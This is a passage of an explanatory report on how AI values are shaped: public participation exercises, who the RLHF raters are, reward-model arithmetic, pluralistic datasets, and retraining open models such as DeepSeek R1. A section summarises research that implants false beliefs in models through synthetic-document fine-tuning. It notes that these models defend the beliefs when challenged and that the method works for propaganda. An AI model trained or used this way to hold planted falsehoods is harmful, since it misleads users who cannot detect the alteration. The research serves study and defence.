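OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in the new text. It changed the document for its real products but did not publish a before-and-after test of its models' answers, so readers can't check whether the correction worked. Anthropic tested its public model, but that test provides little evidence about Claude.

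### Later rounds and smaller experiments

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment. The release notes list three more updates to the Spec up to August 2026, on subjects such as mental health, teenagers and false premises in users' questions, but don't attribute any of them to collective alignment. This is weak evidence that public input has stopped, since the notes give only a summary. OpenAI has also released CoVal, a dataset of criteria that surveyed people gave for judging answers. OpenAI describes it as a tool for understanding disagreement and says the criteria represent the participants' views, not the company's.

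Researchers have tried more intensive participation with smaller groups. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops with the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia that was designing a chatbot-like interface. The editors discussed how AI might affect their work and examined texts that a model had written. Editors often recognise a bad entry immediately without being able to state the rule it breaks, so working on actual texts brought out standards that a survey might miss. The workshops produced a written "editorial standard" for the model's output, which the editors are meant to keep revising.

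The editors had more influence than the participants in either company's exercise, but their standard applies only to one encyclopedia's interface. That interface runs on a model that another company has already trained to its own standards, and the encyclopedia can't afford to build a replacement.

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep a diary of language model answers that didn't fit their needs. In workshops two weeks later, the participants described unexpected answers, failed tasks or a lack of social tact, but rarely violations of an ethical principle. They suggested controls such as sliders for adjusting a model, and some chose not to use models at all for certain work. The participants came from the organisers' academic networks, so other users might have different complaints. But the results suggest that a vote on general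 principles would miss many of the problems people notice.

### How much power did the participants have?

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. She had seen officials invite residents of poor neighbourhoods to meetings about urban renewal and then carry out their original plans. Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation and therapy at the bottom, through informing, consultation and placation, to partnership, delegated power and citizen control at the top.

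In a consultation, officials ask people for their views but don't promise that those views will affect the decision. Placation gives some members of the public an advisory role, but officials still decide which advice to follow. In a partnership, officials and the public share the decision under rules that neither can change alone. Arnstein called informing, consultation and placation tokenism because people can give their views but can't make officials act on them.

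| | Anthropic's exercise | OpenAI's survey | Encyclopedia workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions? | Participants, after 21 examples and within the moderators' limits | OpenAI | Researchers, using the editors' own work |
| Who decided? | Votes chose most of the test model's principles; Anthropic decided what went into Claude | OpenAI's internal review | Editors and researchers together |
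| Who could refuse the result? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The encyclopedia |
| Rung | Placation for the test model, consultation for Claude | Consultation | Partnership, for the interface only |

The grades are debatable. A scoring rule determined the principles for Anthropic's test model, and the company did not remove the ones it disliked, which comes close to partnership. But the organisers wrote that rule and could have changed it. The encyclopedia's editors also work for the institution that runs the interface, so their participation resembles professional more than public control.

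Giving participants more power is not obviously better here, although Arnstein's ladder treats it that way. If OpenAI had been bound by its participants' preferences, it might have had to allow tailored political persuasion. The participants judged one answer at a time and had no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign generated a million of them. OpenAI had good grounds for refusing, but it could also refuse a proposal to avoid expense or embarrassment, and the participants would have no way to appeal. An outside panel with the power to reject the company's reasons would reduce this problem without making survey results binding.

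### The charge of participation-washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane and colleagues (2020) warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation gains credit for involving people without giving them real influence. They also warned that participation can be exploitative, because an organisation may benefit from people's knowledge and work while giving them little in return.

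Studies of actual practice give the charge some support. *Going Public* (Groves and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people, including practitioners at commercial AI labs. They generally thought participation was worthwhile, but described it as expensive, scattered across their companies and hard to do without exploiting people. The labs also had little incentive to disclose what they did. Groves and colleagues concluded that the labs' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power to decide. The interviews predate Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's survey, and a sample of 12 is too small to establish how common each practice is.

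In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues (2023) looked beyond the large companies, reviewing published projects and interviewing researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people or collected their preferences, but few let them help decide what a system was for or whether to build it. Consultation therefore seems to be normal across the field, not just at firms with a lot of computing power.

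Enni and colleagues argue that attempts to democratise AI often amount to "sourcing" values, in which an organisation collects people's opinions, combines them mathematically and interprets the result without involving those people. This describes OpenAI's survey fairly well and the Polis vote partly. Polis participants could not discuss a statement or revise it after reading an objection, although they could submit a better statement.

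The best argument that the two companies wanted more than good publicity is that they disclosed an unusual amount. Anthropic and its partner published the votes, the code and a long list of their judgment calls, including some they regretted. OpenAI released its participants' responses and named proposals it had not adopted. Outsiders can use this material to recalculate the consensus scores or dispute a decision to reject a proposal. A company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to give critics so much to use.

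Both teams also limit their claims. Huang and colleagues do not present their results as the will of the American public. They warn that their work could distract from public input into a company's organisation and governance, which it does not address. OpenAI lists legitimacy as a limitation of its study, because people may not trust a process with so many automated steps.

These replies answer an accusation of deception better than one of tokenism, because a company can be honest about a consultation that changes very little. Tokenism would be harder to allege if a developer promised in advance to adopt any proposal that passed a certain threshold, or to publish a reason for each refusal and let the participants respond.

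### Questions outside the survey

Both exercises asked how a model should answer, but the public may care at least as much about how companies make models. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). They asked whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent.

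| | AI practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Against training without consent | 64% | 90% |
| In favour | 31% | 4% |

Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may see licensing as slow and expensive, and that many have a financial interest in building models quickly. Apart from self-interest, they mention that a strict consent rule could put developers at a disadvantage to competitors in countries with looser laws. The two groups also differed on less practical matters, as 74% of the public strongly believed that AI can't be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners.

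The survey is a poor guide to the size of these gaps. The researchers recruited people through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange surveys, and most respondents lived in Europe. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. But a much larger Pew survey in the United States also found a divide. AI experts were considerably more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medicine, education and the economy.

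A developer's employees are therefore unlikely to substitute well for the public, even when dozens of them contribute to a specification. The majority in both groups held the same view on consent, but many developers train on copyrighted text without asking anyway. Neither Anthropic's vote nor OpenAI's survey could have changed this, because a constitution or a Model Spec governs a model's answers, not what the company may collect to train it.

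## Who rates the answers, and does a wider pool of raters change the model?

OpenAI used its survey participants' rankings of chatbot answers to revise a document. Paid raters influence a model more directly, because developers train it on their judgments. A rater typically reads a request and two or more possible answers, then picks the best one or ranks them all. Training on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is part of post-training, which can shift a model's national slant, and the choice of raters may be one reason.

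### Who the raters have been

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed what developers had published about six families of models, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI rated InstructGPT's answers. Of these raters, 53% were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university degree.

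OpenAI chose these contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which content was sensitive. Recruiting from more countries has less effect if a developer keeps only the people who agree with its staff. The ratings also depended on OpenAI's instructions, which told raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

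Anthropic gave its raters more freedom in 2022, mostly letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It hired mainly US workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 68% were White, and more than 70% had a degree.

Developers have since published much less. Chalkidis found no description of the raters for GPT-4 or later OpenAI models. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention several companies that supply workers to compare answers and look for safety problems, but don't give the workers' demographics.

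*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Twelve of the questions concern how a company acquired its data, including the instructions it gave to data workers. OpenAI earned 1 of these 12 points, Anthropic 3, Google and Meta 4 each, and IBM all 12. IBM's score suggests that companies can publish this information if they want to. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, but 55 of the questions were new and some of the old ones were stricter, so the fall overstates the change in disclosure.

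Pay varies widely. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, said in 2025 that his company paid $95 an hour on average and its rivals about $30. But Business Insider also reported that Mercor paid $16 an hour for some work that contractors wanted to boycott but could not afford to refuse. Some of them had earned up to $60 an hour on earlier Mercor projects. Scale AI had recently cut a team of contractors who did "generalist" work.

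Raters have also complained about their treatment. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, cites reports that the contractor GlobalLogic fired workers who were improving Google's Gemini after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers in Dublin went on strike at Covalen, whose services to Meta include AI training. Mercor's contractors have sued the company over its handling of their personal data (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). However, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that most of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair.

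A rater who depends on getting the next contract has a reason to choose the answer the guidelines seem to favour. Choosing this way would make ratings more consistent but a less accurate record of what the rater thinks.

Many ratings now come from AI models. Meta acknowledged that most of Llama 3's post-training data was model-generated, and Chalkidis could not tell from OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 documents whether the companies still trained on human comparisons. An AI rater can apply a written principle to millions of answers at little cost. This gives more influence to the people who write the principle and train the AI rater, and less to contractors.

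### From a comparison to an answer

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply says that healing takes time, and another offers comfort through the user's faith. The developer shows both replies to many raters, and 60% prefer the secular one.

The developer uses such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the raters' choices:

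share preferring A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Only the gap between the two answers' scores matters. If raters split 60–40 between the answers, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If raters rank several answers, the developer splits each ranking into pairs. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

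The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from its starting behaviour, because a model that pursues the score alone can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. In theory, the best balance between score and penalty is

new chance of an answer ∝ starting chance × e^(score / penalty strength)

where "∝" means "in proportion to". With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a model that starts out giving each reply half the time, the gap of 0.41 makes the secular reply about 58 times as likely as the religious one. The chatbot gives it 98% of the time.

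Now suppose the developer doubles the pool, and only 30% of the new raters prefer the secular reply. The share across the whole pool falls from 60% to 45%, and the chatbot gives the secular reply 12% of the time.

| Raters who prefer the secular reply | Score gap | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | -0.20 | 12% |

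A change of 15 percentage points among the raters therefore changes the model's behaviour by 86 points. The pool determines the model's default reply, and widening it has switched that default rather than produced a mixture of replies. With a penalty strength of 1, the model would match the raters exactly, giving the secular reply 60% of the time under the first pool and 45% under the second.

In practice, training only approximates the ideal balance, and a reward model learns from many thousands of requests at once, so its score for one reply also depends on ratings of other replies. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Its basic form has the same theoretical target, so it can exaggerate a small majority in the same way.

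### Who does the choosing

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 models in late 2023. Many of the conversations were about the participants' values or subjects that divide their communities, and the participants rated the answers on a sliding scale. They included groups meant to match the UK and US populations by age, gender and ethnicity. All the participants spoke English, and the whole sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

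The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample, found the model each group rated highest, and calculated how much other Americans in the study liked it. They also drew groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Chance explains much of this. If 60% of a population prefers one answer, a random group of ten will have a majority for the other about one time in six. Groups of 100 men also chose models that the US sample as a whole liked less than the ones mixed groups of 100 chose.

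Less expectedly, the white-only groups' choices seemed to suit the whole US sample better than the mixed groups' choices did, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer that checked only the average rating could conclude that the narrower pool was better, without seeing that non-white participants were worse off.

In the US sample, even the most popular model was participants' favourite in only 45% of the comparisons that included it. Most comparisons were between four models, where chance would give 25%.

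Rankings also varied by region. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven places among participants in Africa, while a Llama model of the same size fell seven places in Asia. Some of this may be noise, because even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues chose among finished models and did not retrain any. Their experiment shows that people's preferences differ enough for it to matter who rates the answers, but it does not show how much a new pool of raters would change a particular chatbot. The models are also old, and the researchers told them to keep their answers to 50 words.

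Recruiting a wider pool can be cheap. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so paying all 1,500 cost about £16,000, excluding staff and recruitment fees. That is far less than the cost of training Olmo 3.

### What the participants asked for

Before the conversations, each participant wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these statements by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, followed by friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%).

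People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources, and others wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. A few wanted it to state unpopular views or reject political correctness. These requests can conflict when most experts agree and a minority of the public disagrees, as with the safety of Covid-19 vaccines.

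On two subjects, participants openly disagreed:

| Subject | Mentioned it | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that behaves like a human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Restrictions on what a model may say | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

The last three columns are shares of the people who mentioned the subject. Supporters of a humanlike model wanted warmth, humour or emotional support, while opponents found it creepy or worried that it would replace human relationships. People also disagreed about whether restrictions were protection or censorship.

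These percentages are approximate. Participants wrote only about 40 words each, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two people who independently sorted a tenth of the statements agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model agreed with the first person about as well, at 0.55, though it found more values in the statements than she did.

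Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such preferences. This is convincing for disagreements between people, because the model's score doesn't depend on who is asking. It is less convincing for another of their examples, people who want a behaviour only when they ask for it, such as rude language in a story. A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so it can learn that swearing suits one request but not another if its training comparisons include both kinds.

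Raters also choose answers that conflict with their stated values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is small, but a rater who can't recognise an error may teach the model to repeat it, and adding more raters won't help unless some of them know the subject.

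A comparison also doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers asked what the user meant, and the rater preferred the longer one. A developer might conclude that the rater likes detail, but the rater wrote that the shorter answer sounded dismissive.

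Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn such explanations into general principles, and added principles from the PRISM participants' statements. In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one that a model had inferred from comparisons alone. Models trained on the two constitutions had similar benchmark scores, but the one trained on people's reasons and values put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. Asking for reasons takes more of each rater's time and still leads to one set of principles for everyone.

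### When the candidate answers are alike

Raters can choose only among the answers they see, and models usually write those answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Meta, compared the range of models' answers with the range of people's preferences.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, each with four possible answers. For most requests, two answers reflected opposite values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer. The opposite values came from two scales that researchers use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security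 to individual self-expression.

People in every country varied widely on both scales. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. That range covered only 41% of the participants' scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

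The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. The participants chose among answers that the researchers had written to differ, while the models wrote freely. The main analysis also left out every case where a participant preferred the ordinary Llama answer, so it is weak evidence about people who were content with what models already write. But the result shows that many people would choose a kind of answer that models rarely offer.

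Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers to the same request included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that emphasised security. This randomness evidently does little to vary the values in the answers.

This limits what a wider pool can achieve. If a model gives a religious reply to the grieving user 1% of the time, only about 4% of sets of four replies will include one. Raters who would have chosen it usually have to pick among secular replies, so the developer doesn't learn what they wanted.

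As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets of answers that included a traditional one rose from 15% to 60%, and the share that included a security-minded one rose from 30% to 53%.

They then tried to train two Llama models towards each end of the two scales. With ordinary candidate answers, even from 21 different models, the trained versions did little better than the originals. With the deliberately varied candidates, the trained versions beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers for training and graded the results. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn these values from varied candidates, but not that people with those values would be more satisfied.

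The team used varied candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of human ratings. It is larger and more international than two earlier public datasets, including the one that Anthropic released in 2022:

| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

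Meta's raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. That is much more than the PRISM participants earned, and at least $12 an hour more than the rate Mercor's contractors complained about.

### Ways to keep disagreement

A developer can protect a minority by combining ratings differently, but the majority may lose instead. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group in which 70% prefer the secular reply, and 20% belong to a group in which only 10% do. Overall, 58% prefer it, so the model in the earlier example would give it 96% of the time. If the developer instead multiplied each reply's share of support in one group by its share in the other, as Anthropic did with its public vote, the secular reply would score 0.07 and the religious one 0.27. The religious reply would win, even though most people in the larger group prefer the secular one.

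A model can include several views in one answer instead of favoring one. It could offer the grieving user both kinds of comfort, or ask whether faith is important to them. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the average participant in each country was close to the middle of both scales, so balanced answers might suit many people. But someone who chose a very traditional answer to one request and a very secular answer to the next would also average near the middle.

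Giving several views makes answers longer, and somebody still has to decide which views to include. This method works for differences of perspective but not for factual errors, since a chatbot that gave two dates for an election would be worse than one that gave the right date. Gemini 3.1 Pro's two-sided answers in The Washington Post's test show that a commercial model can routinely present more than one view.

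A developer could also let users choose, by offering several versions of a model or one that adapts to each person's instructions and past ratings. The Llama experiment suggests that fine-tuning can produce versions with clearly different values. In PRISM, 12% of participants asked for some form of customisation, and about 1% explicitly rejected it.

Each version needs its own training and safety tests, and a model that adapts to individuals has to collect data about them. It may also adapt to their mistakes. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of Covid-19 vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. A model that learned from this person's ratings would become less accurate. One proposal is to let people adjust a model only within community limits, but someone has to set those limits. Users who never change the settings would still get the developer's default.

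A third method matches the model's answers to the population's spread of opinion, so that the model gives the secular reply 60% of the time if 60% of people prefer it. Ordinary training tends to exaggerate the majority's share instead, as Liu and colleagues found with survey answers.

Matching the spread also requires many more ratings of each request. Community Alignment has 2,582 requests with at least ten raters each, unusually many for a public dataset. But with ten raters and a true share of 60%, the typical sampling error is about 15 percentage points, so the measured share could be 45%. Reducing the error to 3 points takes about 270 raters. If each comparison took one minute at $28 an hour, that would cost about $125 per request. A developer could afford this for a few thousand disputed subjects, but not for everything users ask.

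Even a perfect match might not help individual users. A religious person who asks for comfort isn't helped by a model that gives religious replies to a random 40% of people. The method makes more sense for a researcher who wants a model to imitate a survey or a writer who wants a realistic range of opinions.

None of the developers' documents that Chalkidis reviewed in 2025 described using such methods, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wrote in 2026 that the methods had not yet reached widely available models. Developers may be using some of them privately, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because most large developers no longer publish who their raters are or how they combine the ratings.

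## Can people outside the leading firms correct or replace a model themselves?

Someone who dislikes how OpenAI combines its ratings cannot retrain ChatGPT, but they can download and retrain another company's model. Perplexity, a search company in San Francisco, did this in 2025 with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that avoided subjects censored in China. Institutions in Switzerland, Singapore, Chile and India have built or adapted models for their own languages, in one case for about half a million dollars.

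### Retraining DeepSeek R1

A fine-tuned copy of a closed model stays on the developer's computers and stops working if the developer retires the original model. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep the result and pass it on, if the licence allows it.

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, and the model gave the refusals and official positions that Chinese content rules encourage. Perplexity objected partly for commercial reasons. Evasive answers about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan made the model less useful for finance, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*.

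Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. The company then built a classifier, a program that recognises text on those topics in several languages, and used it to find questions from its own users who had given permission. This produced about 40,000 prompts, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. A company without millions of users would have had to make up the questions. Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on curated questions and answers and called the new model R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

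The computing was cheap. Suppose each question and answer came to 2,000 tokens, or 80 million in total. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the usual rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 80 million ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 operations

which is less than half of the $60 fine-tuning example. Memory is a bigger obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone fill 17 Nvidia H100s, and training usually needs several times as much space. A university could rent a large enough cluster for a day, but most hobbyists could not.

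Perplexity's download page for *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human judges and language models looked for evasive or overly sanitised answers. The company also found that the retrained model did as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning.

Microsoft retrained R1 two months later, using about 350,000 examples on blocked topics. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty et al., 2025) compares Microsoft's version with R1 1776 and the original R1 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. Microsoft's version responded to 99.3% of the prompts, R1 1776 to 99.1%, and the original to about 45%. When asked for the pros and cons of population control, the original gave an answer praising the Chinese government's population policies. Both retrained models listed arguments on each side and mentioned coercion.

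Hassan and colleagues attributed R1 1776's lower marks for answer quality to its use of templates. A language model gave the marks, and Microsoft was comparing a rival's model with its own. Microsoft had removed some of DeepSeek's restrictions from its version but added others, training it on 110,000 examples about safety and when to decline a request. When asked for the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man", Microsoft's version refused, citing copyright, while the other two models tried to supply them.

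### What later audits found

A model can answer a question and still repeat propaganda. China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media, tested Perplexity's free version of R1 1776 within weeks of its release. The model handled most contested subjects with more nuance than the original in English, but it had hardly changed in Chinese. It still described Taiwan as "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and praised the government's record on human rights in Xinjiang, and a test that counted only refusals would have passed both answers.

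*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found a different problem in a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it runs on fewer chips. The compressed version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including human rights and China's political system, none of which the uncompressed version refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model during development but served the compressed one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

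Compression might explain some of what China Media Project saw a month earlier. It isn't a very good explanation, though, because the compressed model refused in both English and Chinese, while the service China Media Project tested had improved in English. Perplexity may simply have had too few good Chinese examples.

The smaller model also provides some evidence about where refusals come from. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 to reason like R1. Llama 3.3 did not refuse these political topics, but the fine-tuned model did, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning, not Llama's pretraining.

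Many companies that offered R1 did not try to correct it. China Media Project found no sign of retraining in Nvidia's trial version, which repeated Chinese state positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. According to Nvidia's product information, developers who use the model are responsible for adapting it. Those developers may lack the money or the knowledge of China to do so, and each would have to repeat the same work.

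### How deeply a correction takes hold

R1 1776 improved much more in one language than in another, so fine-tuning doesn't always correct every answer it should. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such changes spread and how well they survive questioning. The researchers added 24 false claims, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

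Their most thorough method was to have a language model write news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. They then fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They compared this method with the most effective of 20 system prompts written by Claude, and with a technique that edits the specific weights linked to a fact.

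One false claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In some tests, the researchers didn't mention the temperature but asked, for example, for software to run a smart oven or an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models given a prompt and models trained on documents usually applied the false claims in such tasks. Editing specific weights mostly failed, often changing only one consequence of a claim.

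The researchers then tested whether the models would keep the claims when challenged. They told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four rounds. The prompted models often gave the claim up. The models trained on invented documents usually kept it and tried to convince Claude by citing details from those documents. Another model, Qwen3 32B, also kept the claims when it reasoned for longer before answering.

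Training instilled claims less firmly when they contradicted basic science. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it.

These results are discouraging for anyone who can change a closed model only through its instructions. A newspaper can put a correction in a system prompt and the model will usually apply it, but a user who argues may get the old answer back. A correction made by training on documents lasts longer and costs little. If the 80,000 documents averaged 1,000 tokens each, training would cost about $50 in computing by the same rule as before, though writing the documents would cost extra.

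Slocum and colleagues tested only false claims. A true correction would probably hold at least as well, because much of the model's other training text would support it. But similar training also works for propaganda, as Waight and colleagues showed with Llama 2. Someone who downloads a model altered this way can't easily tell, because when challenged, the model will repeat a plausible falsehood about as consistently as a fact.

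### Building a model for a region

Perplexity had to change a model's answers on about 300 topics. A country that appears too rarely in a model's training text has a much bigger job. It can pretrain a new model or continue pretraining an existing one on local text.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre pretrained themselves. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, so it is almost exactly the size of the $9 million pretraining example. Training it took about 6 million chip-hours, which would have cost $12 million at $2 an hour. The developers also published the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, so an outsider can look for the source of a wrong answer.

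AI Singapore, a national research programme, pretrained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023 for the languages of Southeast Asia. The larger had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 980 billion tokens of text. Later versions instead adapt models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, companies that had spent far more on their models' general ability than Singapore could.

Sarvam, a Bengaluru company and India's best-known developer, moved from adapting a foreign model to pretraining its own. In May 2025, it released an adapted version of a model from the French company Mistral, and critics asked why a national champion was fine-tuning a foreign model. In February 2026, it presented two models that it had pretrained, with 30 and 105 billion parameters, using chips that the Indian government subsidised.

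Latam-GPT, coordinated by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), is the cheapest of these projects. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reports $550,000 in funding from CENIA and a regional development bank. The team continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B on about 297 billion tokens, with data from 20 countries and help from more than 75 institutions, according to the model card on Hugging Face. Brookings reports that the data includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

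| Project | Starting point | Training text | Computing | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | From scratch | 15 trillion tokens | About 6 million chip-hours | At least 20 million Swiss francs for the wider programme, plus computing time |
| SEA-LION 7B (2023) | From scratch | 980 billion tokens | About 135,000 chip-hours | 70 million Singapore dollars for the wider programme |
| Latam-GPT 1.0 | Llama 3.1 70B | 297 billion tokens | About 87,000 chip-hours (estimate) | $550,000 |
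| Sarvam 30B | From scratch | 16 trillion tokens | Shared an allocation of 4,096 H100s | About $11 million in subsidised computing |

The budgets cover different things, so they show only the rough scale of each project. The chips differ too, and SEA-LION's were older and slower. The figure for Latam-GPT comes from the same rule and chip speed as the earlier examples:

6 × 70 billion × 297 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 operations

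This is about 87,000 chip-hours, or $173,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens takes 50 times as much computing, which is the main reason to adapt an existing model instead of training a new one.

### Do local models know more?

Apertus translated between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, better than Llama 3.3 70B did. Sarvam reported that its adapted Mistral model improved by about 20% on average on Indian-language tests. Featherless' *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2* (2026) describes a Basque version of Llama that beats the original on Basque tests and comes close to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet when people or judges compare answers directly. All three compare a local model with a general one trained on little text in the language.

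For large languages the gains are harder to find. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, built a test of more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the culture of 20 Latin American countries. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, was the only regional model with a score:

| Model | Questions on Spanish-speaking Latin America | Questions on Spain |
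|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5% | 88.0% |
| PatagonIA | 82.0% | 86.9% |
| Mistral-medium | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-large | 85.4% | 87.6% |

All four models answered in Spanish. PatagonIA did slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini on questions about Latin America but worse than both Mistral models. It scored higher on Spain than on its own region, although the questions about Spain may have been easier.

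The row for Latam-GPT was still blank, and its developers had promised a technical report but not yet published one, so nobody outside the project can say how much training on its 297 billion tokens improved Llama. Even a good score on this test might not show that the new data helped, because a language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and nearly every large developer trains on Wikipedia. Testing whether Colombian textbooks helped would require questions about things that are in the textbooks but not in Wikipedia.

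Sarashina2.2, the small Japanese model that was strong on culture and weaker on mathematics, is still the best evidence that local text can make up for a model's small size. A regional developer can probably expect the same trade-off, which suits a school history service better than a general assistant.

### What an adapted model inherits

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so Latam-GPT's regional text makes up about 2% of the model's total training data. Training on that text last gives it more influence, but answers on any subject it doesn't cover still depend on the data Meta chose. Latam-GPT is also subject to Meta's licence and built on a base model from July 2024.

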